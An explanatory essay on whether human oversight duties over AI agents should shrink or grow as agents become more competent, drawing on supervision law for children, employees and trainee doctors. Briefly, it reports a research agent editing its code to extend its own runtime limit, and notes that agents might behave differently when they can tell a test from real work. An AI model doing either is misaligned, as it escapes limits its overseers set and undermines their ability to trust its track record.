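# Should human oversight duties shrink or grow as AI agents become more competent?

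## What it means to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little or no instruction along the way. Overseeing one means supervising its work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Most people would expect whoever starts an agent to do this, much as they expect an employer to supervise a new hire. But agents now work too fast and for too long for anyone to follow every step, and on some jobs they seldom make mistakes. It is no longer obvious what duties their supervisors have, or whether those duties should shrink or grow as agents improve.

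### What agents can do alone

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent goes on to act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. It gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user hasn't specified which platforms the agent may use, how often it should report back, or whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents, and probably hasn't thought about these questions.

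Giving an AI agent a task means delegating discretion as well as action, according to *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's primer for the research institute Data & Society. A language model interprets the goal and turns it into a plan, and a layer of software around the model carries out the plan with tools, memory and outside services. Either stage can fail, so the software can run without error and still do something the user never wanted. One of the primer's examples is the AI Scientist, a research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, but it should have tried to make the experiments faster.

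Agents of this kind are now a consumer product. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects.

Technical work is better measured, because OpenAI tracks how its own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the rise may reflect better delegation. Unaided success also varied widely by type of task, and OpenAI put it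 at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention at least once.

Figures like these describe how long a task would take a human, not how long an agent can run by itself. The evaluation group METR uses a similar measure, the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent is usually several times faster than the human. Since May 2026, the page has also carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. An older result on the page covers tasks of roughly an hour and a half to three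 hours. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A "50%" agent may therefore be reliable on one task and consistently fail another of similar length, so an overseer can infer little about the second from a good record on the first.

Teams of agents are the extreme case. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, though they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 smaller results from an earlier version. Nobody reads the work of 1,000 agents as it happens. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes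 the general point that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

### Who stands around the agent

Overseeing an AI agent involves three parties. The overseer is the person assigned to supervise the agent, or who does so by default because nobody else does. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent into use. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. These are often two different companies, since many companies that sell agents rent the underlying model from another.

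One person can fill two of these roles. A subscriber who lets a Dot do the shopping is both deployer and overseer, with OpenAI as developer. In a business, different people usually fill the roles, and the overseer may be an employee who chose neither the software nor its settings. Passi and Singh think this employee is often put in a bad position. They list four things that oversight requires: knowing what the agent can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and being able to intervene in time. In the products they examined, builders put most of their effort into intervention, which is of little use to an overseer who can't tell when to intervene. Builders did this partly because a confirmation button is easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done.

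### Three ways of overseeing

The strictest form of oversight is to approve each action. Before acting, the agent shows an approval prompt, a request for human permission, and waits for an answer. This lets the overseer veto an action before it causes harm. But it also removes much of the reason for having an agent, so developers commonly let users reserve prompts for more consequential steps, such as deleting files.

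Another way to oversee an agent is to watch a log, a plan or some other display while it works, and interrupt it if necessary. The difficulty is knowing what to look at. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory that tests agents on data about walking fruit flies, where the lead researcher showed them a quick check. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase; if they don't, something has already gone wrong. This is a good cue because a person can take it in at a glance, but it won't catch everything. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks fine.

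The overseer can instead audit the results afterwards, along with the record of how the agent reached them. In the same laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so checking the answer alone would not have exposed the error. The team went back over the steps and found that the agent had used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to average. Auditing the steps takes much longer, however. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to settle one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

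Passi and Singh divide oversight a little differently. They count approval prompts as a kind of real-time monitoring, and they add a practice they call steering, which means deciding before the agent starts which folders it may open, how much it may spend, and which steps need permission. These decisions determine how much there will be to monitor.

A human does not have to do every check. In Anthropic's Fermat experiment, one program screened every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed every action offline. Software did the approving and auditing, while people designed the checks and decided whether to trust them.

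### An invented example

In an invented example, a wholesale firm uses an agent to pay 1,000 supplier invoices a month, and an accounts clerk oversees it. At first the agent gets one payment in 50 wrong, or 20 a month. After several upgrades, it gets one in 5,000 wrong, or about one every five months. A human check costs $1 per payment at both stages.

Checking everything therefore costs $1,000 a month throughout. If the clerk catches every error, the firm spends $50 per error caught in the early days and $5,000 per error caught later. Whether $5,000 is too much depends on how large a wrong payment can be. One way to decide is the Hand formula, a test of negligence that weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent. The clerk is also unlikely to catch every error, because people tend to check less once a system has been reliable, a tendency called automation complacency.

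### The legal terms

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which mostly means having to pay for it. Suppose the agent sends a supplier's money to a stranger's account, and the supplier, short of cash, suffers a loss. (A real supplier would probably sue for breach of contract, and many courts restrict negligence claims over purely financial loss. The case is only here to show the parts.)

To win a negligence claim, the supplier would have to show duty, breach and causation. Duty means that the law required the defendant to take care to avoid this sort of harm to this sort of person. Breach means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care, which is the care a sensible person would take in the same circumstances. Causation means that the breach led to an actual loss. A careless overseer can therefore escape liability if the clerk skipped the check but the false bank details were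 so convincing that no ordinary check would have exposed them.

Under US law, someone who has others act for them can be at fault for choosing them badly (negligent hiring) or for failing to take reasonable care in monitoring and controlling them (negligent supervision). How much supervision is reasonable depends on the context. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies both ideas to AI agents. It suggests that a firm's original choice of an agent would raise a question of negligent hiring, while the agent's own choice of other agents for parts of the job would more likely raise one of negligent supervision.

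In both of those cases the supervisor has done something wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful, because of the relationship between them. Employers are not normally liable in this way for independent contractors. Strict liability doesn't depend on care at all, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product however diligent it was.

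AI agents don't fit neatly into existing legal categories. Software is partly like a product and partly like a service. Gabison and Xian think that greater autonomy makes an agent more like a service, so that negligence and perhaps vicarious liability suit it better. Other scholars they cite prefer strict product liability, because a user may be unable to find a defect, let alone fix it. The word "agent" can also mislead. The standard American statement of agency law, which Kolt quotes, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. Software is not a legal person and can't agree to anything in that sense. Comparisons between an AI agent and an employee are therefore analogies, and a court would have to decide how far to take them.

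### What "shrink" and "grow" could mean

"Duty" has a narrow meaning in court, where a duty either exists or doesn't. People who argue about whether oversight duties should shrink or grow usually use the word more loosely, and may mean any of three things.

People who say oversight duties should shrink or grow may mean the amount of attention an overseer owes, such as how many payments a clerk must check or how many hours a day someone must watch. They may mean how strict the standard is, since an overseer might answer only for gross carelessness, for ordinary carelessness, or for anything short of what a trained professional would have done. Or they may mean how much of the liability falls on the overseer rather than on the deployer and the developer. In a negligence case, the amount of attention and the standard tend to merge, because the court asks whether the attention was reasonable.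 Even so, either can change without the other, and the overseer's share of the liability can change independently of both.

After the agent improves, the firm cuts the clerk's checks from 1,000 payments a month to 50, so the clerk now owes 95% less attention. But the agent no longer makes crude errors, and the rare errors that remain are hard to spot. A glance at the name and the amount used to be enough, but the firm now expects the clerk to examine each of the 50 payments as a trained auditor would, and treats anything less as a failure. The firm also used to take part of every loss out of the clerk's bonus. It has now signed a contract that requires the software company to cover any wrong payment, so the clerk no longer bears any of the loss. The clerk's duty has shrunk in hours and financial liability, but the standard of care has risen.

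There are four main positions on how oversight duties should change as AI agents become more competent. The first is that overseers should owe less, and the second is that they should owe more. The third is that the duty should change in kind, with limits set in advance and audits afterwards replacing constant watching. The fourth is that liability should move from the individual overseer to the companies that deploy and develop the agent.

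## How the law grades supervision of children, employees and trainees

Each of these positions depends on how supervision should respond to ability. Courts have long had to decide this for people under supervision, or "charges", such as children, employees and trainees. Judges developed their rules in cases about real accidents and crimes, and the rulings contain more developed versions of several arguments that people now make about AI agents.

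### What American parents must do

Many American courts start from section 316 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 316, parents must take reasonable care to control a minor child so that the child doesn't intentionally hurt anyone or create an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. They owe this duty only if they know or have reason to know that they can control the child, and know or should know that there is a need and an opportunity to do so.

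The Illinois Appellate Court's *Lott v. Strang* (2000) repeats an illustration from the Restatement in which a parent hears that their six-year-old is firing a rifle at a target in the street and does nothing, and the child accidentally shoots a pedestrian in the leg. The parent can be liable for failing to take the rifle away, but not for the child's shot. The Montana Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Crisafulli v. Bass* (2001), a case about a boy who rode a bicycle into a spectator at an auction. The court had earlier rejected section 316 of the Restatement because it thought the rule made parents pay for their children's wrongs. In *Crisafulli*, it accepted the rule because it concluded that parents pay only for their own carelessness.

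A parent's liability for a child's actions can depend heavily on what the parent knew, as the California Court of Appeal's 1956 decision in *Singer v. Marx* shows. Nine-year-old Tim Marx threw a rock that hit eight-year-old Denise Singer in the eye. According to the evidence, a neighbour had complained to Tim's mother about the rocks, and his school principal had told her that he threw clods of earth at the principal's car. She had made him sit in a chair or write that he would not throw pebbles, but he kept throwing. The court held that a jury could find her negligent. It dismissed the claim against the father, who had the same power over Tim, because nothing showed that he knew about the rocks.

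A parent's ability to control the child matters as much as what the parent knew. In *Moore v. Crumpton* (North Carolina Supreme Court, 1982), a 17-year-old left home at night, drunk and on drugs, and raped a woman at knifepoint. His parents knew that he used drugs and had been involved in an assault with a weapon a year or more before. They had also taken him to psychologists and counsellors and tried a private school, and two professionals had told them that he wasn't disposed to violence. The court held neither parent liable. The mother had moved out the month before and no longer had custody. The court thought that the father, who had another child at home to care for, could have done little more short of guarding his son 24 hours a day.

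The Alaska Supreme Court's *Dinsmore-Poff v. Alvord* (1999) drew on *Moore* in a harder case, because there the parents certainly knew that their son was dangerous. Brian Hall had been violent since early childhood, and at 15 he shot a boy in the hand with a stolen pistol. He did well on probation, and the authorities ended it early. About five months later, aged 17, he murdered two men with a stolen gun after an argument between the occupants of two cars. One victim's mother sued Hall's mother and stepfather, who had neither enforced a curfew nor regularly searched his belongings. The court considered four questions relevant:

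1. Did the parents respond properly to the earlier acts of violence?
2. Did they make reasonable general efforts to control him afterwards?
3. Should they have foreseen the need to prevent this particular incident?
4. If so, did they make reasonable efforts to prevent it?

Nobody disputed the answer to the first question. The plaintiff's argument about the curfew and the searches came under the second, and the court called it her most plausible. But it held that she first had to show that the parents had reason to know of a specific, present need to restrain Hall, and she had no evidence of one. They didn't know he had a gun, and they learned only after the murder that he had probably helped beat a boy at a Halloween party the previous autumn.

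The court worried that after any violent act, a plaintiff can nearly always think of stricter supervision that might have revealed the danger to the parents. If that were enough to make parents liable, parents of a violent child would become "insurers and prison wardens" until the child turned 18. Overseers of AI agents have the same worry, because agents leave long logs, and after an accident somebody will usually find a line that a more diligent overseer could have read.

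The court in *Dinsmore-Poff* applied section 316 only because both sides had accepted it, which weakens the case as authority. Three state supreme courts had by then refused to adopt the section, all in cases about teenagers and serious crimes. One of them, Montana's, reversed itself two years later, but Justice Jim Rice of that court objected that the idea of "controlling" a child came from an earlier generation, and that most parents would claim virtually no control over a teenager driving downtown.

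### When the danger is known

A specific warning increases the duty, sometimes sharply. In *Duncan v. Rzonca*, an Illinois case that the *Lott* judges discussed, a bank employee brought her three-year-old son to work, and he pressed a silent alarm under her desk. When she brought him again six days later, a colleague told her what he had done and asked her to keep him away from the button. He pressed it again that day, and a police officer was hurt while responding. The court allowed the officer's claim against the mother, who had been warned about this exact act and was close enough to prevent it.

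In *Lott*, a teenager who had hit a sheriff's car a year earlier crossed the centre line, allegedly drunk, and injured a woman and her son. The Illinois Appellate Court dismissed the claim against his parents. It held that one crash didn't make another likely and that section 316 doesn't oblige parents to regulate a child's behaviour continuously. The dissenting judge found it startling that parents need not concern themselves with how a child new to driving behaves on the road. The judges' disagreement resembles the one about AI agents. The majority saw supervision as stepping in at a dangerous moment, while the dissenter saw it as deciding, week by week, whether the boy should have the car.

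The harshest consequences for parents have come in Michigan, under criminal law. In November 2021 Ethan Crumbley, then 15, killed four students at his high school with his father's handgun. Earlier that day, counsellors had called his parents in to discuss his drawing of a gun with the words "the thoughts won't stop", but they did not take him home. In 2024 separate juries convicted his parents, Jennifer and James Crumbley, of involuntary manslaughter. They were the first parents in the United States convicted of a crime over a mass shooting by their child.

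Both parents are serving 10 to 15 years, and their convictions stand while their appeals are pending. ABC News' *Oxford High School mass shooter Ethan Crumbley's parents ask that their convictions be tossed* (2026) reports that they were denied new trials in June 2025 and that the Michigan Court of Appeals heard their appeals on December 8, 2026. Jennifer Crumbley's lawyer argued that the trial judge should not have told jurors about a parent's duty in tort (the law of civil wrongs) to control a child, because that duty takes no account of crimes a child plans in secret. The prosecutor answered that the case was about the parents' own gross negligence. Much of the appeal is about how specific a warning must be. The Alaska parents knew of a shooting that had happened 21 months earlier, whereas the Crumbleys had seen a drawing of a gun on the day of their son's attack.

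### Supervision under German law

German law puts the burden of proof on the supervisor. Under section 832 of the German Civil Code (BGB), anyone required by law to supervise a minor must pay for damage the minor unlawfully causes to others, unless the supervisor shows that they supervised properly or that the damage would have happened anyway. The Alaska plaintiff lost because she could not show what the parents should have known, whereas a German court would have required the parents to show that they had done enough. The burden of proof could matter a lot for AI agents, since the deployer usually holds the logs and the injured person has never seen them.

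Still, the reversed burden hasn't led German judges to demand constant watching. OLG Düsseldorf (1995), a regional appeal court ruling, concerned a parked car hit by stones from a primary-school playground. The judges held that the extent of supervision depends on the children's age and character, how foreseeable the harm is, and what can reasonably be expected of the supervisor. After an earlier incident, the teachers had explained the danger again and repeated the ban on throwing stones. Supervising the known stone-thrower more closely for a while might also have been appropriate. But nobody had to watch every child all the time, which the judges thought would stop children from learning to act independently.

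The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied section 832 to computers in 2012. A 13-year-old had installed file-sharing programs, and 1,147 pieces of music were available for download over his family's internet connection. Two courts in Cologne held his father liable, and the higher one thought the father should have regularly checked what was on the computer. The federal court disagreed, as *BGH* (Schuetze, 2012) explains. Parents of a normally developed 13-year-old generally do enough if they regularly tell the child that file sharing is forbidden. They need to monitor the child's internet use only if they have specific reasons to suspect something illegal.

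According to the official summary of the Bundesgerichtshof's *Morpheus* ruling (2012), parents may instruct a child instead of monitoring him only if he follows their basic rules. A parent who knew that a child ignored instructions could hardly rely on having given them. By the same reasoning, a written instruction to an agent could replace monitoring only to the extent that the agent had a record of obeying such instructions.

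### What the charge answers for

As a parent's duty shrinks, the child's own liability grows. The California Court of Appeal held that nine-year-old Tim Marx had to take the care that children of similar age, mental capacity and experience ordinarily take, and it left a jury to decide whether he had. Under the California rule the court cited, a four-year-old can't be negligent, because a child that young can't foresee what careless behaviour may lead to. But a four-year-old can be liable for battery, which requires only that the child meant to hit someone.

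American courts make an exception for activities that normally only adults do. In *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979), a 13-year-old was driving a snowmobile when his 11-year-old passenger lost the full use of a thumb. The Washington Supreme Court held the driver to an adult's standard. A powerful machine is as dangerous when a child drives it, and other people cannot allow for the driver's age. If the same rule applied to AI agents, an agent doing an accountant's work would have to meet an accountant's standard, however new it was to the job.

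Under section 828 of the German code, a child under seven is never responsible for damage. A child aged seven to nine isn't responsible for accidents with motor vehicles or trains, unless he caused the injury on purpose, because children of this age misjudge the speed and distance of traffic. The exemption doesn't apply when the traffic isn't moving. *Pay Attention to your Kids Playing on the Sidewalk*, a short legal note, describes a 2004 ruling that a nine-year-old had to pay for running into a correctly parked car during a skateboard race. In all other cases, children under 18 are responsible if they had the insight to recognise their responsibility.

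The table below shows roughly how the two kinds of grading fit together. Its last row comes from a 2014 ruling about adult relatives who share an internet connection.

| Charge | Own liability for carelessness in Germany | What courts have expected of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-old | None | An occasional look in a playground |
| Eight- or nine-year-old | Yes, with enough insight, but not for accidents in moving traffic | May let the child play outdoors, out of reach |
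| 13-year-old | Yes, with enough insight | Clear rules on file sharing, and monitoring only after specific signs of wrongdoing |
| Adult relative | Full | Neither rules nor monitoring without specific signs of wrongdoing |

If a child and a supervisor are both liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from either under section 840, but between the two the child normally bears it alone. If the child isn't responsible and the victim can't get compensation from a supervisor, section 829 lets a court order the child to pay whatever is fair, taking both sides' means into account. For example, a six-year-old with a large inheritance may have to pay something.

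### Employees

An employee's competence matters to negligent supervision but not to vicarious liability, under which the employer pays however skilled the employee was. Under vicarious liability, a better employee saves the employer money only by causing fewer accidents. Negligent supervision is most useful to a victim when the employee did something outside the job, which vicarious liability usually doesn't cover. Gabison and Xian illustrate how negligent supervision might apply to AI agents with the example of an agent that draws up plans for a public library, chooses the materials and orders them. It needs more supervision than an agent that books a holiday, because its mistakes could do more harm.

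Under section 831, German employers are liable for damage that an employee unlawfully causes while carrying out a task, unless they show that they chose and managed the employee with reasonable care or that the damage would have happened anyway. In BGH (1966), a butcher's driver had hit a parked vehicle, and its owner argued that the butcher should have carried out surprise inspections. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument. The butcher and his brother had ridden along so often that the driver no longer thought of their presence as an inspection, and they had found nothing wrong. In a very similar earlier case, the court had accepted about two years of accident-free driving, together with someone often riding along, as evidence of care.

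The driver's good record therefore reduced the duty to supervise him, but only because the judges believed it showed how he behaved when he didn't feel watched. An agent's record would be weaker evidence if the agent could tell a test from real work. And if the developer replaces the underlying model, the agent is arguably like a new driver who doesn't have those two years of safe trips.

Choosing someone for reasons other than competence makes supervision more important. *Tort Law — § 831 BGB (Haftung für den Verrichtungsgehilfen)*, a list of German cases, includes one from 1956 in which a landlord's leases made the ground-floor tenants responsible for sanding a path. In one building, the tenant was a 76-year-old widow. Somebody slipped on the snow, and the landlord was liable. Because the tenants had not been chosen for their competence, the sanding needed more supervision, and a manager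 who had three blocks to look after was not enough. The same reasoning would count against firms that choose an AI agent because it is cheap and then give one employee dozens of agents to oversee.

### Handing over the keys

People can also be at fault for giving a car, a gun or another dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. This is called negligent entrustment. The Montana Supreme Court quoted a comparison between parents who don't control a dangerous child and owners who lend a vehicle to a known reckless driver. Both are at fault for their own carelessness. But the owner's careless act is lending the vehicle, so being miles away when the driver crashed is not a defense.

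The duty to supervise depends almost entirely on the competence of the person being supervised. An owner can lend a car to a good driver without going along. Similarly, the High Court of Australia held in 1945 that the parents of a 13-year-old who hit another boy in the eye with a catapult had not breached any duty. The boy had shown no vicious tendencies, and his parents had warned him of the danger and forbidden him to use the catapult away from home.

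Giving an agent access, such as a password, a spending limit or permission to delete files, is like giving someone car keys. If an agent connected to a firm's bank account made a wrong payment, the firm could argue under section 316 that the payment took a fraction of a second and nobody had an opportunity to stop it. That argument would fail under a rule like negligent entrustment, because the firm had as much time as it wanted before it connected the account. The firm would have to defend its decision to trust that agent with that much money.

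### Trainee doctors

Courts usually grade supervision after something has gone wrong, but the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American training programmes for new doctors, grades it in advance. It distinguishes three levels. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is in the room or follows the treatment live by video. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is immediately available to give advice or take over, but isn't watching. Under oversight, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, the senior doctor reviews the case afterwards and gives feedback.

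Medical trainees begin under direct supervision, and their teachers give them more authority as they show they can handle it. Even then, each programme must specify events that require a trainee to contact the senior doctor. A trainee trusted to run a ward overnight may still have to call before moving a patient to intensive care.

In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide separately for each professional activity how far to trust a trainee. A trainee might stitch wounds alone but still need someone in the room for a difficult birth. This suits AI agents well, given the uneven results METR found. If supervisors relaxed oversight of every task because an agent performed well overall, they would relax it for the tasks the agent always fails as well as those it always completes.

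Trainees are also responsible for their own work, and they can sometimes meet that responsibility by asking for help. In the English case of *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading. A more senior doctor checked at his request and missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that inexperience was no excuse, because patients are entitled to the standard of care that goes with the post. But it found that the junior doctor had met the standard by consulting his senior, and that the senior doctor had been negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the mistake had caused the baby's blindness.) Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, a person who checks a trainee's work at the trainee's request is responsible for that check. The same reasoning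 would count against an overseer who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them.

### Danger, control and competence

In nearly all these cases, the duty to supervise depends on the danger the supervisor knew or should have known about, and on the supervisor's real ability to do something about it. Competence matters only through its effect on these two factors. A competent person makes fewer mistakes, so there is less harm to foresee. A competent human is also harder to control. For example, a 17-year-old can leave the house at night much more easily than a three-year-old can. Both effects reduce a parent's duty as a child grows up.

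Competence does not protect against bad intentions, however. Brian Hall was more dangerous at 17 than at seven, partly because he was more capable. Neither court thought that a capable teenager was safe. Hall's parents escaped liability because they had no specific warning, and the father in *Moore* escaped it partly because he had so little control.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

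An agent can become more competent without becoming harder to control. A firm can withdraw its passwords, cap its spending or shut it down, and so long as the agent doesn't interfere, these measures work as well on a better model as on a worse one. The father in *Moore* could not stay awake every night, but in Anthropic's Fermat experiment a program screened every command the agents gave. The Düsseldorf court accepted leaving children unwatched partly because they need privacy and room to grow up, and agents don't need either. If agents remain stoppable, the argument for relaxing supervision has to rest almost entirely on their making fewer serious mistakes.

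The ability to stop an agent is of little use without an opportunity to do so, which Section 316 also requires. An overseer who learns of a bad payment an hour later had no opportunity to stop it. As agents get faster, overseers may keep all of their formal power but lose most of their chances to use it. That power would then matter mainly before the agent starts, when someone decides what it may access.

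An agent also differs from a teenager in that it can't be held liable. In *Lott*, the claim against the parents failed, but the victims could still sue the dead driver's estate, and he seems to have had his own insurance. An agent has no estate or insurance. Gabison and Xian note that past attempts to treat an AI system as a separate legal entity have failed, and they expect future ones to fail too. So if the overseer's duty shrinks and nothing else changes, victims bear more of the loss. Most teenagers can't pay much either, but they can be sued and may be more careful for that reason, whereas an agent has nothing to lose. Legal personality for agents and employer-style liability for deployers are two proposals for addressing this problem.

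The last difference is that agents are copied, so a fault in one copy is probably present in every other. Tim Marx's habit of throwing rocks, by contrast, gave his neighbours no reason to expect the same of other nine-year-olds. Suppose that 2,000 firms like the invented wholesaler all use its upgraded invoice agent. Each firm sees an error about once every five months and may reasonably attribute it to bad luck, but together they have 400 errors a month. If a particular invoice format causes the errors, and a large supplier adopts that format, hundreds of firms could have errors in the same week.

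None of the 2,000 overseers has had the kind of warning Tim's mother had when two people told her about the rocks. The developer might, if the firms report their errors, but it isn't supervising anyone's payments. A rule based on what the supervisor knew works well when a parent and child live in the same house, but much less well when the evidence is spread over 2,000 companies. Whether an overseer should know about faults found elsewhere therefore matters much more for agents than it did for children.

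Copying does make AI agents easier to test and correct. A developer can run the same agent through a task 10,000 times before anyone relies on it, which no hospital can do with a trainee, and one correction to the model can reach every firm that uses it.

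## The case for smaller duties as agents improve

When an agent makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, the checking can do more harm than good. This is the strongest argument for letting overseers do less, and it doesn't depend on the cost of their time.

Suppose the wholesale firm's clerk reviews every payment, catches half of the agent's errors, and wrongly changes one correct payment in 1,000. At first, the agent gets 100 of 5,000 payments wrong. The clerk fixes 50 of them and introduces about five new errors, so the review is well worth having. After the upgrades, the agent gets one payment in 5,000 wrong. The clerk has an even chance of catching it but still introduces about five errors. The firm would now make fewer wrong payments without the review, even though the clerk is as accurate as before.

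This assumes that the clerk's mistakes are as bad as the agent's. If the clerk can only hold a payment and not alter it, each of those five mistakes causes a delay, whereas a payment to a fraudster may never be recovered. Ignoring the clerk's wages, the review would still be worthwhile if a wrong payment cost more than ten times as much as a delayed one.

### Is the law biased against machines?

Two American law professors think that legislators rarely make this kind of comparison. Woods, in *Robophobia*, argues that people tolerate risks from each other that they won't accept from machines, and that this prejudice has shaped law and policy. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people on Arizona's roads that year, and the governor changed no policy in response.

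Woods would judge a machine against whoever would otherwise do the job. He would sometimes accept a worse machine, such as a self-driving car 20% worse than human drivers, if wide use would soon make it much better. He also suggests reversing the default, so that anyone who wanted a human surgeon or taxi driver instead of a robot would have to justify that choice.

Woods is especially sceptical of keeping a human "in the loop". He thinks that in some settings a fully automated system is safest, a human alone is next, and a human working with an automated system is least safe. He cites Megan Stevenson's research on American judges who received an algorithm's advice about releasing defendants before trial. Most of the judges ignored or overruled the advice. Where people misuse good advice, he would consider banning either partly automated systems or human involvement.

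One of his own statistics fits badly with that ranking. Tesla reported one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one for every 492,000 miles on American roads generally. The comparison is rough, because drivers mostly use such features on motorways, where crashes are rarer. These cars also had human drivers who were supposed to be supervising, so the figures are at most evidence that a human and a machine together can do better than a human alone.

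Woods accepts that people have good reasons to be wary of machines. A machine that is better on average may still be worse for a particular group, and its maker may gain too much power. He also accepts that people sometimes trust machines too much, a problem that a campaign against "robophobia" could make worse.

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes a legal right to demand automated systems that outperform people, along with a duty to deploy them. Under her proposal, the law would prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. She finds it ironic that European and American legislators insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, because human error does the most harm in those cases.

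Lobel wants lawmakers to compare humans and machines on six points: performance, how many people each can serve, how easy their decisions are to explain, how easy their failures are to trace, how fast they improve, and who is liable for the harm they cause. This test is more demanding than accuracy alone. An AI agent might make fewer errors than an accountant and still do worse on liability, because a victim can sue the accountant.

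Her best precedent comes from aviation. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots therefore have to give up the controls in the conditions where a small error matters most. But they stay in the cockpit, so the rule supports giving a defined task to tested equipment and is only weak support for removing the supervisor.

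### Directors who don't check

Company directors are also overseers, and Fagan (2026) expects their duties to shrink in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. He imagines a tax-preparation company whose software scans the tax code and updates its own advice. Today, the board might have to consider whether human specialists should double-check the changes. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan argues, directors could probably fulfil their duties without any human verification.

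They would still have to make sure the software remained better than people, but Fagan thinks this could take as little effort as checking that the company had installed the latest version. Accountants are not expected to redo a calculator's sums by hand. The law already lets managers rely on subordinates if they have good-faith reasons to trust them, and Fagan would extend this to algorithms. He acknowledges that others disagree, including the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, who argues that boards must keep some power to overrule an AI system.

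The calculator is a weak analogy. It adds every pair of numbers equally well, whereas an agent can handle one tax rule perfectly and get the next one wrong. An update can also introduce errors. Somebody has to compare the software with the specialists to know that it is still better, which probably means paying specialists to check a sample of its work. Under Fagan's argument, directors would not have to verify every answer, but they would still have to find out how good the answers are.

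### Do human reviewers make results worse?

The best-known evidence on combining people with AI is now mainly of historical interest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

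People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a human made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision, much as an overseer does when answering an approval prompt.

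In one set of experiments, adding a person to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. Combinations did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options, although the gain for creative tasks (g = 0.19) was not statistically significant.

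Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone presented a new version, for which AI agents found and analysed 420 papers on generative AI. Again, human-AI combinations beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers). Combinations did better where humans and AI handled separate parts of the work, though that may reflect other differences between the experiments.

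Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically how adding a human reviewer can make results worse. Let v(A) be the most that the AI's information could reduce expected losses, and v(A, H) the most that the AI's and the human's information could reduce them together. A perfect reviewer would never make things worse, because v(A, H) can't be smaller than v(A). But real reviewers use the information imperfectly, which raises expected losses by some amount, P. In this framework, the human and the AI together beat the AI alone only if v(A, H) − v(A) is greater than P.

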